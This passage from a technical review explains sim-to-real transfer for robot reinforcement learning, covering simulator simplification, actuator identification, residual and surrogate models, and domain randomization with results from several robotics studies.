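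It is also debatable which simulator was more accurate. Boston Dynamics keeps Spot's walking controller secret, so the full-physics simulator used a different one. That controller could become unstable at high speed, and the policies learned to command low speeds and then got stuck near obstacles. The real Spot follows velocity commands well. For a policy that outputs only velocity commands, assuming that the robot moves as commanded was more accurate than simulating the wrong controller in detail.

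Truong and colleagues also made the simple simulator more accurate by recording 6,000 differences between commanded and actual velocity on Spot and adding similar noise to training. Success on the real robot stayed at 100%, and a score for how direct the route was rose from 83% to as much as 89%. This took far less work than simulating the legs.

The result depends on the manufacturer's controller, which kept Spot upright whatever the policy commanded. The robot's collision avoidance also stayed on, so it could come close to the furniture without hitting it. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that motion-only simulation would not work for dexterous manipulation or learning to walk, and they call high-fidelity simulators essential for such tasks.

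### What faster simulators have changed

Speed is a weaker reason to simplify physics than it was in 2022, because physics simulators that run on graphics processors have spread. *Sim2Real Reinforcement Learning for Soccer skills* (2025) reports that one of them, Isaac Gym, is 100 to 1,000 times faster than simulators that run on ordinary processors. According to *Isaac Lab* (2025), this cut training times from days to hours. A tenfold slowdown matters much less if full physics still provides enough experience within a few hours.

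Simple simulators have become faster too. *JaxNaviSim* (2026), which simulates ship navigation, runs about 530,000 steps a second on a consumer graphics card, roughly 170 times as fast as an earlier simulator using 32 parallel processes. Contact is harder to speed up because, as *UniLab* (2026) points out, graphics processors suit regular calculations, while collisions and changing contacts need more specialized engineering. Simplifying a simulator therefore still makes it faster, perhaps most of all in tasks with a lot of contact, where simplification is also most likely to leave out something important.

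*FlashNav* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) used a very simple simulator, a flat map on which robots move without legs, wheels or forces. It took between 30 and 50 seconds to train navigation policies for a wheeled robot, a four-legged robot, a humanoid and a robot with an F-shaped base. Each robot then reached its goal in all five real-world trials in a room with static obstacles.

Twenty trials are not many, and each robot had only one such room, but the choice of what to keep is still instructive. The simulator models each robot's sensors, speed limits and outline, including the notches in the F, since the outline determines whether the robot will fit through a gap. A low-level controller on each robot carries out the velocity commands. In a separate simulated benchmark, Wang and colleagues had to cap the robot's speed near obstacles because delayed commands could cause collisions. A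 sensitivity ranking should reveal this sort of problem before deployment.

Faster physics simulation doesn't address the second half of Truong and colleagues' argument, which is that a policy trained on inaccurate physics can adapt to the errors. Ten times as much training gives it ten times as much opportunity to do so.

### Training without the noise

The full-physics simulator modeled Spot inaccurately, but *The Indoor-Training Effect* (Bono, Madan and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents sometimes learn better in an inaccurate environment even when the alternative is an exactly accurate one. The name refers to tennis players who master their strokes indoors, away from the wind.

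Bono and colleagues built 60 variants of the video games PacMan, Pong and Breakout. To make a noisy variant, they added random noise to the probability of every transition in the game, so that moves the rules normally forbid could occasionally happen. They trained one agent in the noisy game and another in the original, and tested both in the noisy game. In several variants of all three games, the agent trained in the original scored higher. On one PacMan layout, this held for two learning algorithms, two ways of exploring and two levels of noise. The same thing happened with more meaningful changes. For example, agents trained against randomly moving ghosts did better against teleporting ghosts than agents trained against the teleporting ones.

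They attribute this result to exploration. The agent trained in the noise-free game did as well as or better than the one trained in the test conditions when both had tried nearly the same actions in the same states. When their experience differed a lot, it tended to do worse, much as a player who has never faced a smash will struggle to return one. The relationship was moderate, with rank correlations of 0.43 in PacMan and 0.26 in Pong.

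No policy can do better in the noisy game than the best policy for that game, so the agents trained in it must have failed to find that policy in their 1,000 episodes. Bono and colleagues drew new noise before each game, so there was probably little in the noise to learn, and it made the results of each action harder to interpret. On this reading, the effect is about how quickly agents learn from limited experience. It is not a reason to leave out of training conditions that would take a robot into new situations, such as kerbs or ice.

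Bono and colleagues point out other limits of their study. All the experiments used games, and the main results come from classical algorithms that store a separate value for every state and action instead of training a neural network.

### Rendering, physics and thrusters

Two robot studies from 2026 found parts of the simulator where accuracy clearly paid off, but not the same parts. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, studied vision-language-action models, which are large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They trained a model on five two-armed tasks, such as stacking bowls, in simulators with better or worse graphics and physics. They then counted successes on a real robot. Averaged over the five tasks, their counts come to:

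| Graphics | Physics | Success on the real robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High quality | Normal | 37.8% |
| Medium quality | Normal | 30.2% |
| Low quality | Normal | 15.2% |
| High quality | Extreme | 30.1% |

In the extreme physics setting, Jin and colleagues cut gravity to half a percent of its real value and friction to a five-hundredth of its normal setting, and made objects bouncier. Training with these physics lowered performance by about eight percentage points, while training with low-quality graphics lowered it by 23. A developer might choose low-quality graphics to save computing time. The drops occurred even though all the training varied the lighting and backgrounds at random, which can sometimes substitute for accuracy.

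In Jin and colleagues' counts, moving from medium- to high-quality graphics helped about as much as the entire change in physics, so the gain seems larger than the marginal one they describe.

The effect also varied widely between tasks, which the average doesn't show. Extreme physics reduced success at stacking bowls only from 63% to 59%, but it halved success at picking up two bottles, from 24% to 12%, and cut success at hitting a block with a hammer from 12% to 3%.

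A more serious reason not to conclude that physics is unimportant for reinforcement learning is that the models in this comparison learned by imitating 100 demonstrations per task. They never searched for reward, so they had no chance to find tricks that work only without gravity. A reinforcement learning agent would have had millions of steps to find them. The models also output target joint angles and left the robot's own motor controllers to produce the necessary forces.

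The other study did use reinforcement learning, and its policy controlled motors much more directly. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception*, Batista, Aravecchia and Pradalier (2026) trained a small vessel to collect floating waste by steering over it. The policy sets the power of two thrusters. In preliminary tests, they found that a microcontroller on the vessel limits how quickly the power can change, so going from full reverse to full ahead takes up to two seconds. The original simulator did not model this limit.

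They measured the limit by recording the signals that reached the motor controllers, and added it to the simulator. For comparison, they also trained a policy without it. They then tested 14 conditions, with 15 target positions each, both in a second simulator and on the water. Success meant passing within 15 cm of the target at the first attempt. These are some of the results on the water:

| Condition | Success | Unnecessary turning (radians) | Thruster effort per metre |
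| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 100% | 0.18 | 32.9 |
| Position data 100 milliseconds late | 100% | 0.21 | 32.9 |
| Severe error in locating the target | 100% | 0.36 | 33.6 |
| Off-centre load of 5.2 kg | 100% | 0.28 | 41.0 |
| Thruster limit missing from training | 73% | 2.15 | 64.4 |
| Thruster limit missing and position data late | 60% | 2.06 | 64.0 |

The policy trained without the limit swung from side to side and used about twice the effort. The extra load raised effort by about a quarter, which would not show up in a ranking by success rate. The late position data did no harm alone, but combined with the missing limit, it coincided with two more failures. Two failures are weak evidence, but the drop was larger in the second simulator, from 93% to 67%. Errors can make each other worse, so the most suspicious ones are worth testing in pairs.

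The thruster and observation results are not quite comparable. Batista and colleagues left the limit out of training, but they added the targeting errors only during testing, to a policy that had already trained with some sensor noise. The targeting errors also did so little damage partly because the vessel can correct its course as it approaches. Its camera's ordinary errors can misplace a target by about a metre from six metres away, but by less than 10 cm from within two metres.

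Batista and colleagues conclude that simulators for this task should model the thrusters accurately first and the water second. They warn against applying that order to other robots and recommend instead ranking errors by their effect on the policy. The order depends on what the policy receives and controls. Jin and colleagues' manipulation models needed accurate images because they received raw images and left the forces to other controllers. The vessel's policy received the coordinates of a target and set the thrusters itself, so it needed an accurate model of the thrusters.

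### When a simplification is safe

A developer can safely simplify part of a simulator when a reliable lower layer in the real system handles what the simulator leaves out. Spot's walking controller filled this role for Truong and colleagues, as did the robots' low-level controllers for Wang and colleagues. Simplifying is riskier for the ultrasound robot because simulators get the contact between probe and body wrong. Qian and colleagues had a conventional force controller press the probe while the policy slid and tilted it. Their policies trained in the undistorted simulator succeeded in 390 of 400 real trials across four target views.

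The lower layer has to follow commands throughout the range the policy will use. Developers can check this on the real machine before training, as Truong and colleagues did when they sent Spot random velocity commands in an empty room and recorded how it moved. The simulator should include any delay or limit the layer adds. The vessel's microcontroller, also a lower layer, caused the worst failures in the study because the policy had trained without it.

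A lower layer can also run out of capacity. When Batista and colleagues halved the commands to one thruster, the vessel still reached 14 of its 15 targets on the first attempt. For the other target, the policy was already commanding full reverse from the weakened thruster, and the vessel could not turn sharply enough.

The same applies to the delivery robot. If its wheel controllers hold the commanded speed on wet paving, the engineers can leave friction out of the simulator and spend the four days on lighting. On ice, the wheels would lose their grip whatever the controllers did, so a robot that works through the winter still needs a simulator with accurate friction.

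## Making the simulated dynamics match the real system

To get accurate values for motor delay and friction, the delivery robot's engineers can measure them on a bench. They can also record the real robot and adjust the simulator until it reproduces the recording, which is called *system identification*. If a few parameters can't describe a component accurately enough, a neural network can replace or correct that part of the simulator.

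Much of this effort goes into modeling *actuators*. An actuator is a motor with its gears and control electronics, and it turns a command, such as a target angle for the knee, into torque (turning force) at the joint. Simulators calculate the motion of rigid limbs well from their masses and lengths. Actuators are harder to simulate because delays, friction, springs and hidden control software all affect the torque.

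The methods differ in what they need from the real system:

| Method | What it needs | What it supplies to the simulator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test stand | A torque sensor and a rig that loads the motor | Torque curves, friction, inertia, delay |
| Replay of recordings | Recorded commands and motion | Values for a few chosen parameters |
| Actuator network | Recorded commands, motion and torque | The whole step from command to torque |
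| Residual model | Recorded commands and motion | A correction to the command or to the resulting motion |
| Surrogate physics | A design file and a lot of computing | Forces that take too long to calculate during training |

### Measuring an actuator on a test stand

To test an actuator on a test stand, engineers remove it from the robot and connect its shaft, through a torque sensor, to a second motor that acts as a brake. Kovalev, Chaikovskaia and colleagues (2026) did this with an actuator from the ROKI-2 robot in *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation*. They sent it a fixed command, gradually increased the braking, and recorded speed and torque whenever the motion was steady. At a steady speed, none of the torque goes into accelerating the motor's own parts, so the sensor measures what the actuator delivers.

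A walking robot's joints speed up and slow down all the time, which steady measurements don't capture. Braking torques above 7 or 8 newton metres also repeatedly damaged the stand's shaft, so Kovalev and colleagues stopped at 5 or 6 and collected little data on heavy loads at low speed.

A test with varying torque can measure what a steady one misses. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Parallel-Link Leg Mechanisms*, drove an actuator with a mixture of torques that alternated at frequencies from 0.1 to 100 hertz, and recorded its speed. For an actuator with inertia J, damping B and delay T, the ratio of speed to torque at angular frequency ω is

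G(ω) = e^(−iωT) / (iωJ + B)

At low frequencies, ωJ is small and the size of the response is about 1/B, which gives the damping. At high frequencies it is about 1/(ωJ), which gives the inertia. The delay makes the response lag by an angle ωT, which grows with frequency, but doesn't change its size. Hong and colleagues found a delay of 3 milliseconds, which shifts the response by only about 1 degree at 1 hertz but by 108 degrees at 100 hertz, so a test limited to low frequencies would have missed it.

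Accurate parameter values can't make up for something missing from the simulator's equations. In the four-legged robot that Hong and colleagues studied, a linkage connects one of each leg's motors to the knee. Engineers often simplify such a leg to a chain with one motor at each joint. When the real thigh swings with the knee angle fixed, both motors turn, so the hip has to accelerate both. The chain model includes only one. After measuring the whole leg, Hong and colleagues raised the simulated inertia at the hip by 77% and the term that couples hip and knee about tenfold.

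They then trained policies to walk in a circle and compared each policy's speed and turning rate in simulation with those of the real robot over five laps. The average difference was 17.3% of the commanded values with the chain model and 9.9% with the corrected one. They also tried heavy domain randomization, varying the legs' inertia in the chain model by up to 50% and their mass by up to 30%. The difference grew to 21.5%. Changing the mass and inertia of individual links can't supply a missing coupling between joints. (These figures show how well each simulator predicted the robot's motion, not how well the robot followed its commands.)

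### Replaying recorded commands

Many robots lack reliable torque sensors, but their joints do report position. Engineers can therefore send a series of commands to the real machine, run the same commands through the simulator, and adjust the simulator until the two motions agree. Kovalev and colleagues minimize

L(z) = (1/MN) Σⱼ Σᵢ ‖W(s′ᵢⱼ(z) − sᵢⱼ)‖²

Here z is the list of parameters to fit, s is the measured state (the joint's angle and speed), and s′ is the state the simulator computes from the same commands. The sums run over N time steps in each of M short segments of the recording, and W weights the errors in angle and speed. The simulator restarts from the measured state at the beginning of each segment, so errors can't build up over the whole recording.

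The researchers attached a 35-centimetre bar to the actuator as a load and sent it commands that combined sine waves of random amplitude and frequency. They used 40-second recordings for fitting and a separate 10-second recording for testing. In the test, each simulator received only the initial state and the commands.

| Model of the actuator | Average position error (milliradians) |
| --- | --- |
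| Network trained on test-stand data | 14.20 |
| Three fitted parameters: stiffness, damping, inertia | 8.73 |
| Neural network fitted to recorded motion | 7.54 |
| Learned correction to the command | 7.17 |
| Best torque at every step, chosen freely | 2.86 |

(A milliradian is about 0.06 degrees. The last row is not a usable actuator model. It shows how closely the simulator could follow the recording if it could apply any torque at any moment.)

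Three parameters provide 82% of the fitted neural network's improvement over the test-stand model. Kovalev and colleagues used a *differentiable* simulator, which can calculate how the error changes with each parameter. An evolutionary search, which tries many parameter values, reached the same error in about the same time, roughly a minute and a half. The differentiable simulator becomes valuable for the neural network, which has about 1,200 parameters. Kovalev and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is somewhat unfair to the test-stand model, whose data lacks heavy loads. The comparison also covers only one motor and one test recording.

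They tested the effect on a walking policy using a different robot, the legged miniPi. They fitted three parameters (inertia, friction and damping) and trained one policy with the fitted values and another with the simulator's defaults. In ten runs of seven seconds each, the policy trained with the fitted values travelled 1.64 metres on average, 46% farther than the other's 1.12. It also turned 27 degrees off course instead of 109. If the commanded speed was 0.4 metres a second, the highest used in training, a perfect run would have covered 2.8 metres. Default values are a weak baseline, though a common one in practice, and neither policy was trained with domain randomization.

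Companies have begun to automate this work. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), a post on NVIDIA's blog, describes a partner firm that uses AI agents to build and calibrate simulation environments for a robot arm that swaps Ethernet cables.

### Learning the actuator from data

The actuators of the four-legged robot ANYmal contain springs, and an earlier set of equations describing these actuators needed nearly a hundred parameters. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, replaced the equations with a small neural network. The network takes the joint's speed and its distance from the commanded position, now and at two moments in the previous 20 milliseconds, and outputs the torque at the joint. A conventional simulator then calculates how the limbs move under that torque. The short history lets the network account for delays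 and for internal states that no sensor measures.

The network learned from less than four minutes of recording. ANYmal recorded its 12 identical actuators simultaneously, 400 times a second, which produced more than a million samples. Unlike the replay method, this approach requires torque measurements, which ANYmal's joints provide.

On recordings held back from training, the network's average error was 0.74 newton metres, compared with 3.55 for an ideal actuator model, which assumes the motor delivers any commanded torque instantly. Walking policies trained with the network worked on the real robot, but those trained with the ideal model fell before completing a step, as did those trained with a detailed hand-built model that the researchers had spent more than a week tuning. In both failed cases the legs shook violently, which Hwangbo and colleagues attribute to delays the models did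 not represent properly.

The method is still in use. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026), in *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, trained a similar network for Unitree's Go1, another four-legged robot, after policies trained without one transferred poorly.

### Correcting the command instead

A robot without torque sensors can't provide the examples that such a network learns from. Researchers can instead keep the simulator's own actuator model and learn a correction to the command it receives. In *ASAP* (2025), a study of agile humanoid motion, the corrected simulator computes

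next state = f_sim(s, a + Δa)

where s is the current state, a is the command, f_sim is the original simulator and Δa is the learned correction. This is a *residual model*, since it represents only what the simulator still gets wrong.

Suppose a real knee moves 9 degrees when the policy commands 10, while the simulated knee moves the full 10. The residual model learns to subtract a degree from that command in simulation, so the policy trains with a knee that falls short and learns to command about 11 degrees to get 10. Engineers leave the correction out when they deploy the policy, because the real knee already falls short.

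In *Contact-UAN*, Fey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) applied this method to Unitree's G1 humanoid. They recorded 6.5 minutes of walking with varied step frequency and foot height. They then trained a network to learn corrections that made the simulated joints follow the recorded ones for about half a second at a time.

Replaying a walk is harder than replaying the motion of a motor on a table, because the simulation has to start with the right forces under the feet. The simulator treats contact as slightly soft, so the force on a foot depends on how far the foot sinks into the ground. Raising the simulated robot by 2 millimetres cut this force by about half, and tilting it by 2 degrees changed the turning force that supports the body by about 45%. Even a perfect measurement of the real robot's height would not ensure the right starting force, because the sinking comes from the simulator's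 contact model. If a replay starts with the wrong force, the network learns to compensate for that error instead of correcting the actuators.

Fey and colleagues therefore trained separate networks to estimate the simulated foot's position from the recent motion of the joints and body. Since a foot in the air has no contact force, they trained these networks only on moments when the foot was on the ground. They tested this in a second simulator with altered actuators. Survival over 20 seconds rose from 49.8% with an estimator trained on all moments to 96.7% with one trained only on ground contact, about as high as with exact starting positions.

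On the real robot, policies trained with the correction used 20% less torque at similar running speeds. At a commanded speed of 3 metres a second, the uncorrected policy overheated the motors within a few seconds and the robot shut itself down, while the corrected policy kept running. In another task, where the robot had to pull on an exercise band with a specified force, the correction reduced the average force error by 43%.

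Training without the correction failed most clearly on jumping. Policies trained with and without it could both imitate a recorded human jump on the real robot. Fey and colleagues then trained both further with a reward for height. The uncorrected policy failed on landing, while the corrected one jumped higher and landed stably, even when pushed. The height reward probably led the uncorrected policy to exploit errors in the simulated motors.

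However, Fey and colleagues changed more than the actuator model. They trained the uncorrected policies with random errors in the joint sensors and in the position of the torso's centre of mass, but removed this variation for the corrected policies. Training on varied robots can produce a cautious policy that wastes effort, so removing the variation may account for part of the 20% saving. The variation is less likely to explain the bad landing, since it normally makes a policy more robust.

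A replay test avoids the problem. Fey and colleagues took commands recorded during running and replayed them in both simulators from the same starting states. The correction reduced the error in total torque by 69%, even though it had learned only from walking.

### Correcting the motion and the senses of a racing drone

A residual model can also correct the simulator's output. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, trained a drone called Swift to race through seven gates. They first trained a policy in a detailed simulator, then used it to fly the drone on the real track for about 50 seconds while an external camera system recorded the drone's exact position. From this recording they built two residual models. One adds the acceleration the simulator missed, estimated from the five most similar moments in the recording.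 The other reproduces the errors in the drone's own estimate of its position and speed, which drifts when fast flight blurs the onboard camera's image. They finished training the policy in the simulator with both corrections added.

Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. In simulated tests with more realistic aerodynamics or noisy position estimates, it completed the course every time, while a policy trained with domain randomization could not finish a lap. Kaufmann and colleagues note that this comparison is not entirely fair, because only Swift had learned from real flights. They repeated the test with noisy estimates after giving the other methods the same noise model. The other methods improved, but Swift was still the only one that reliably completed the track.

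Such a close fit applies only to one drone on one track. Swift could fail if the lighting changed, and it wasn't trained to recover from a crash, whereas the human pilots could recover if their drones still flew. According to *SkyDreamer* (2025), a different autonomous drone has since achieved the first champion-level win in an externally organized competition.

### Fast stand-ins for expensive physics

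Sometimes engineers know the equations, but solving them during training would take too long. For example, *computational fluid dynamics* software can calculate the force of water on a vehicle of any shape, but one calculation can take minutes, and reinforcement learning needs millions. Engineers can instead use a *surrogate*, a neural network that learns to predict the results from examples calculated in advance.

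Roche, Van Mooy and colleagues (2026), in *CORL-AUV*, built a surrogate that predicts drag on a 26-kilogram underwater vehicle with six thrusters. The vehicle can move along three axes and rotate about three, and the drag depends on all six speeds. Their fluid solver took about 100 seconds per case, or two days for 10,000 cases on 48 processors. Covering all combinations of the six speeds equally well would have required 100 million cases, or about 55 years at that rate. Instead, they calculated drag for straight motion and for rotation separately, trained a network on each, and added the two predictions. This leaves out some interactions between moving and turning, but keeps those among the three directions of motion and among the three rotations. The surrogate is 700,000 times faster than running the solver at every step of training, and a policy trains in 15 minutes or less.

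They compared it with two simpler drag models. The first treats the vehicle as a box with the same mass and inertia, a common shortcut that needs no measurements. The second comes from system identification. The researchers drove the real vehicle along or around one axis at a time, cut the thrusters and recorded how it slowed down, in 89 usable trials. For each direction of travel they fitted a drag coefficient d in

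m × dv/dt = −d × v

where v is the speed and m the effective mass, and they used an equation of the same form for each rotation.

The first field test took place in a calm bay in the US Virgin Islands. The vehicle followed a U-shaped path with three 4-metre sides, five times for each drag model, which gave 15 segments per model. The policy trained with the surrogate had a median tracking error 19% lower than the policy trained with the box model, used 31% less control effort and was 11% faster.

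Roche and colleagues then ran tank tests of three reward settings with each drag model. At each corner of the path, the vehicle had to come within 20 centimetres of a waypoint and face within 25 degrees of the right direction. Policies trained with the surrogate reached the most waypoints overall, and their results varied least with the reward setting. The box model's results varied widely between settings.

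For the hardest test, they attached 0.907 kilograms to the stern, which was only 3.5% of the vehicle's mass but enough to shift its balance. They took the best reward setting for each drag model and trained a new policy with domain randomization that they calculated was wide enough to cover the added weight. Each policy attempted a three-waypoint path five times.

| Drag model in training | Average force error against the fluid solver | Forecast from simulated reward | Waypoints reached with added weight |
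| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Box | 18.5 newtons | Failure | 0 of 15 |
| System identification | 27.2 newtons | Success | 0 of 15 |
| Surrogate | 8.3 newtons | Success | 15 of 15 |

The fitted model did worst on average force even though it was the only one based on data from the real vehicle. One reason is that the trials contained mostly slow motion. The fitted model was more accurate than the box at low speeds but less accurate above about 0.43 metres a second. The second column favours the surrogate because its reference is the fluid solver, whose output the surrogate was trained on.

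The equation makes this worse because it models drag as proportional to speed, while drag on a body like this grows roughly with the square of speed. A line fitted at 0.2 metres per second would predict four times as much drag at 0.8 metres per second, when the actual increase is closer to 16 times.

The fitted model also treats each axis separately, because the researchers could not easily repeat combined motions with the real vehicle. Sideways and turning forces also act on a real vehicle when it moves forward at a slight angle. Roche and colleagues think the surrogate does better largely because it can represent this coupling between axes. The added weight may have made coupling more important by tilting the vehicle. They did not test a surrogate without coupling, so the data can't separate this explanation from the effect of speed.

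The problem didn't show up in the simulated reward because the reward came from the same faulty drag model. The randomization didn't help either, since it varied the vehicle's volume and balance but left the drag model unchanged.

The difference between fifteen successes and none rests on a smaller sample than the counts suggest. The test used only one policy per drag model, and another training run could have turned out differently. The waypoints also came in sequence, so five failures at the first waypoint would be enough to score 0 out of 15. The 15 ocean segments likewise came from five runs per model, with a small current along two sides of the path. The study shows that better drag modelling can matter a great deal on this vehicle, but the size of the gains is uncertain.

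### How fitting goes wrong

The most common problem is probably that the recording leaves out important behaviour, as with the underwater vehicle's slow trials or Singh's recording without falls. Hwangbo and colleagues moved ANYmal's feet at 1 to 25 cycles a second and pushed the robot by hand while recording. When the movements covered too narrow a range of frequencies, the simulated robot oscillated unnaturally during training. Even with good data, the network's error rose from 0.74 to 0.97 newton metres on recordings of the trained policies, whose movements differed from those in its training data.

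A model *overfits* when it matches the noise in a recording along with the system's behaviour. Kovalev and colleagues' measurements of speed were noisier than those of position. When they included speed in the objective, the position error of the model with freely chosen torques rose from 2.86 to about 9.95 milliradians, while the error of the three-parameter model stayed near 8.73 however heavily speed was weighted. Segment length had a similar effect, with the neural network's error falling from 25.5 milliradians for two-step segments to 7.0 for four-step segments. A model with few parameters has less freedom to follow noise, so it makes sense to start with one and add complexity only if it improves predictions of new recordings.

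Errors can also cancel out. The underwater vehicle's equation has the solution

v(t) = v₀ × e^(−(d/m)t)

so a recording of it slowing down determines only the ratio of drag to effective mass. If the assumed mass is 20% too high, the fitted drag will also be 20% too high, and the simulated vehicle will still slow down exactly like the real one. The error appears when the thrusters are on, because the same thrust then produces too little acceleration.

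Repeating a fit doesn't reveal errors elsewhere in the simulator. Kovalev and colleagues ran their three-parameter fit 25 times from different starting values and got almost identical answers, which shows that the recording determines the three values once everything else in the simulator is fixed. But if something else is wrong, such as a missing friction term, the fit will compensate for it in the same way every time.

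Measuring a second quantity can expose errors that cancel out in the first. Hong and colleagues had their robot rock back and forth with its feet in place. In every simulator they tested, the rocking speed matched the real robot's to within 5% of its range, so checking only the motion would not have ruled any of them out. They also measured the force under one foot with a force plate, and the typical error in force was 27.1 newtons with the chain model and about 10 with the corrected ones.

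Finally, the machine changes after the recording as motors heat up, batteries run down and parts wear. Kaufmann and colleagues included the battery's falling voltage in their simulator, but Fey and colleagues' correction does not account for motor temperature, which changes too slowly to show up clearly in a few minutes of data. Some policies tolerate a good deal of change. Hwangbo and colleagues used theirs heavily for more than three months without retraining, during which ANYmal gained about 2 kilograms of equipment and a drive with a spring three times as stiff. Training on 30 versions of the robot with slightly different masses and joint positions may have helped. For a robot in regular service, engineers can repeat the original test commands at each maintenance visit and refit the simulator if it no longer reproduces the motion.

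## Covering the range of conditions the agent will meet

A simulator fitted to the delivery robot on a dry day in May won't match it on an icy one in December. The engineers can't measure every condition in advance, but they can train the robot in many versions of the simulator. The usual method is *domain randomization*, which varies the simulator's parameters from episode to episode so that the policy must cope with all of the versions. The review *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes an early success from 2017, in which an object detector trained only on artificial images with random textures, lighting and camera positions located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres.

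### Average and worst-case training

Domain randomization has three steps:

1. Choose the parameters to vary, such as friction, payload and motor delay. A list of values for all of them is called ξ.
2. Choose a distribution p(ξ), which sets how often each combination of values occurs. The simplest choice makes every value between two limits equally likely.
3. Draw a new ξ from p at the start of each episode, and train the policy to

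maximize over policies E[J(π; ξ)], with ξ drawn from p

Here J(π; ξ) is the expected return of policy π in a simulator with parameters ξ. The engineers could instead train for the worst case:

maximize over policies [ minimum over ξ of J(π; ξ) ]

Suppose the delivery robot meets three surfaces equally often, and its return is the number of parcels it delivers per shift (the figures are invented):

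| Policy | Dry | Wet | Icy | Average | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast | 50 | 45 | 10 | 35 | 10 |
| Cautious | 32 | 31 | 27 | 30 | 27 |

Average-case training selects the fast policy, and worst-case training selects the cautious one. The average depends on p, so the cautious policy would also have the better average if more than about 48% of episodes were icy and the rest were split equally between dry and wet.

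Worst-case training fails if it includes conditions under which no policy can succeed. If one of the conditions is a flooded street on which no policy delivers anything, every policy has a worst case of zero, so the worst case can't distinguish better policies from worse ones. Curtis, Li and colleagues (2025) raise this problem in *Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills* when discussing adversarial methods, which search for parameters that defeat the current policy. These methods typically assume that every environment they find is solvable.

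Average-case training can fail on safety. *SPiDR* (2025) gives an example in which this training always produces a policy that breaks a safety limit in the real system, whatever distribution over simulators the engineers choose and however close each simulator is to the real system. As in the loading bay, the policy goes where the simulators underestimate the danger.

### Policies that infer the conditions

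Instead of always driving fast or always driving cautiously, the robot could accelerate briefly at the start of each shift to see whether its wheels slip, and then choose the driving style that suits the surface. If the test reduces deliveries by two per shift, this policy delivers 48 parcels on dry paving, 43 on wet and 25 on ice. Its average of 38.7 is higher than that of either fixed policy, although worst-case training would still choose the cautious one.

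Mathematically, ξ is a hidden part of the state, so the policy needs a memory to infer it, like the one Kedia and colleagues gave their tool-using policy. If the slip test raises the average return, the policy can learn it during training without anyone programming it.

The best-known evidence comes from OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019). The researchers trained a policy with memory in randomized simulations of a five-fingered hand. In 10,000 simulated trials, the policy took about 5.6 seconds to turn the cube over the first time and about 4 seconds once it had practised. Awkward starting positions caused part of the initial delay, so the researchers also erased the policy's memory partway through a trial. The next flip was slower, and then the policy sped up again. When they disabled a random joint, failures jumped and then gradually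 declined.

They also trained a separate small network to predict the simulator's parameters from the policy's memory. At the start of a trial, the network was little better than chance at predicting whether the cube was larger or smaller than average, but within seconds it was right more than 80% of the time. For the cube's mass, it reached only 50% to 60%, perhaps because mass matters less when the hand moves the cube slowly and deliberately.

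### Choosing the ranges

If the training ranges are too narrow, the real system may lie outside them. If they are too wide, the policy may learn cautious behaviour that is safe across the whole range but does not perform well in any part of it. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compares three settings for a walking humanoid. The typical error in forward speed was 0.345 metres a second with narrow ranges, 0.265 with wide ones and 0.201 with ranges in between. Errors in sideways speed and turning hardly changed. Overly wide ranges were therefore less harmful here than overly narrow ones, but the best ranges for one humanoid may not suit another.

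Wide ranges can also stop a policy from learning at all. *Multimodal Fusion for Sim2real Transfer in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that strong randomization makes training diverge. To avoid this, its method starts with little variation and widens the ranges once the policy succeeds often enough.

The shape of the distribution matters as well as its limits. *Physical AI* points out that a range containing the true value is of little use if the distribution puts almost no probability near that value. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) describes an easy way to distort a distribution by accident. Static friction, which resists the start of sliding, must be at least as large as dynamic friction, which acts during sliding. The standard software draws the two independently and lowers the dynamic value if it exceeds the static one. If both had the same range, the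 two values would be equal in half of all episodes. The bicycle's developers instead draw the dynamic value first and then choose a static value above it.

Drawing each parameter independently can also produce combinations that don't occur in reality, such as a heavy parcel that is as easy to spin as a light one. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that these can teach a policy the wrong behavior. For tasks that need precision, it recommends measuring the important dynamics first and randomizing only what remains uncertain. Some parameters may not be worth varying. The bicycle's developers saw no clear benefit, in simulation or on real trails, from randomizing the strength of its motor control.

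Recorded data can help set the distribution. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) analyses methods that fit p(ξ) to recordings of the real system, so that most episodes use plausible values. *F4R* (2026) instead reconstructs each real failure in simulation, varies the parameters that seem to have caused it, and keeps unrelated ones fixed or nearly fixed.

### Widening the ranges automatically

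Akkaya and colleagues automated the choice of ranges. Their algorithm starts with a single simulator, calibrated to the real hand, and then repeats these steps:

1. Pick a parameter at random and set it to the upper or lower end of its current range. Draw all the others from their own ranges.
2. Run the policy and record how well it does.
3. After enough runs at that end of the range, take the average. If it is above a high threshold, move the end outwards. If it is below a low threshold, move it inwards.

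The ranges therefore grow as the policy improves. By the end of training, gravity varied between 6 and 14 metres per second squared, compared with a true value of about 9.8.

They first tested the method on turning a plain block to a series of target positions. The score was the number of successes in a row, up to 50. For each policy, they ran 500 simulated trials, all with the same manually chosen ranges, and ten trials on the real hand.

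| Ranges in training | Score in simulation | Score on the real hand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, small | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic, medium | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic, large | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, extra large | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| Automatic, largest | 46.7 | 32.0 |

Only the policies trained with hand-chosen and large automatic ranges can be compared directly, because they trained for the same time with the same settings, but the team had tuned the hand-chosen ranges for an earlier version of the hardware. The rest of the trend reflects both wider ranges and longer training, because the ranges widen as training goes on. The last two policies also used more computing power.

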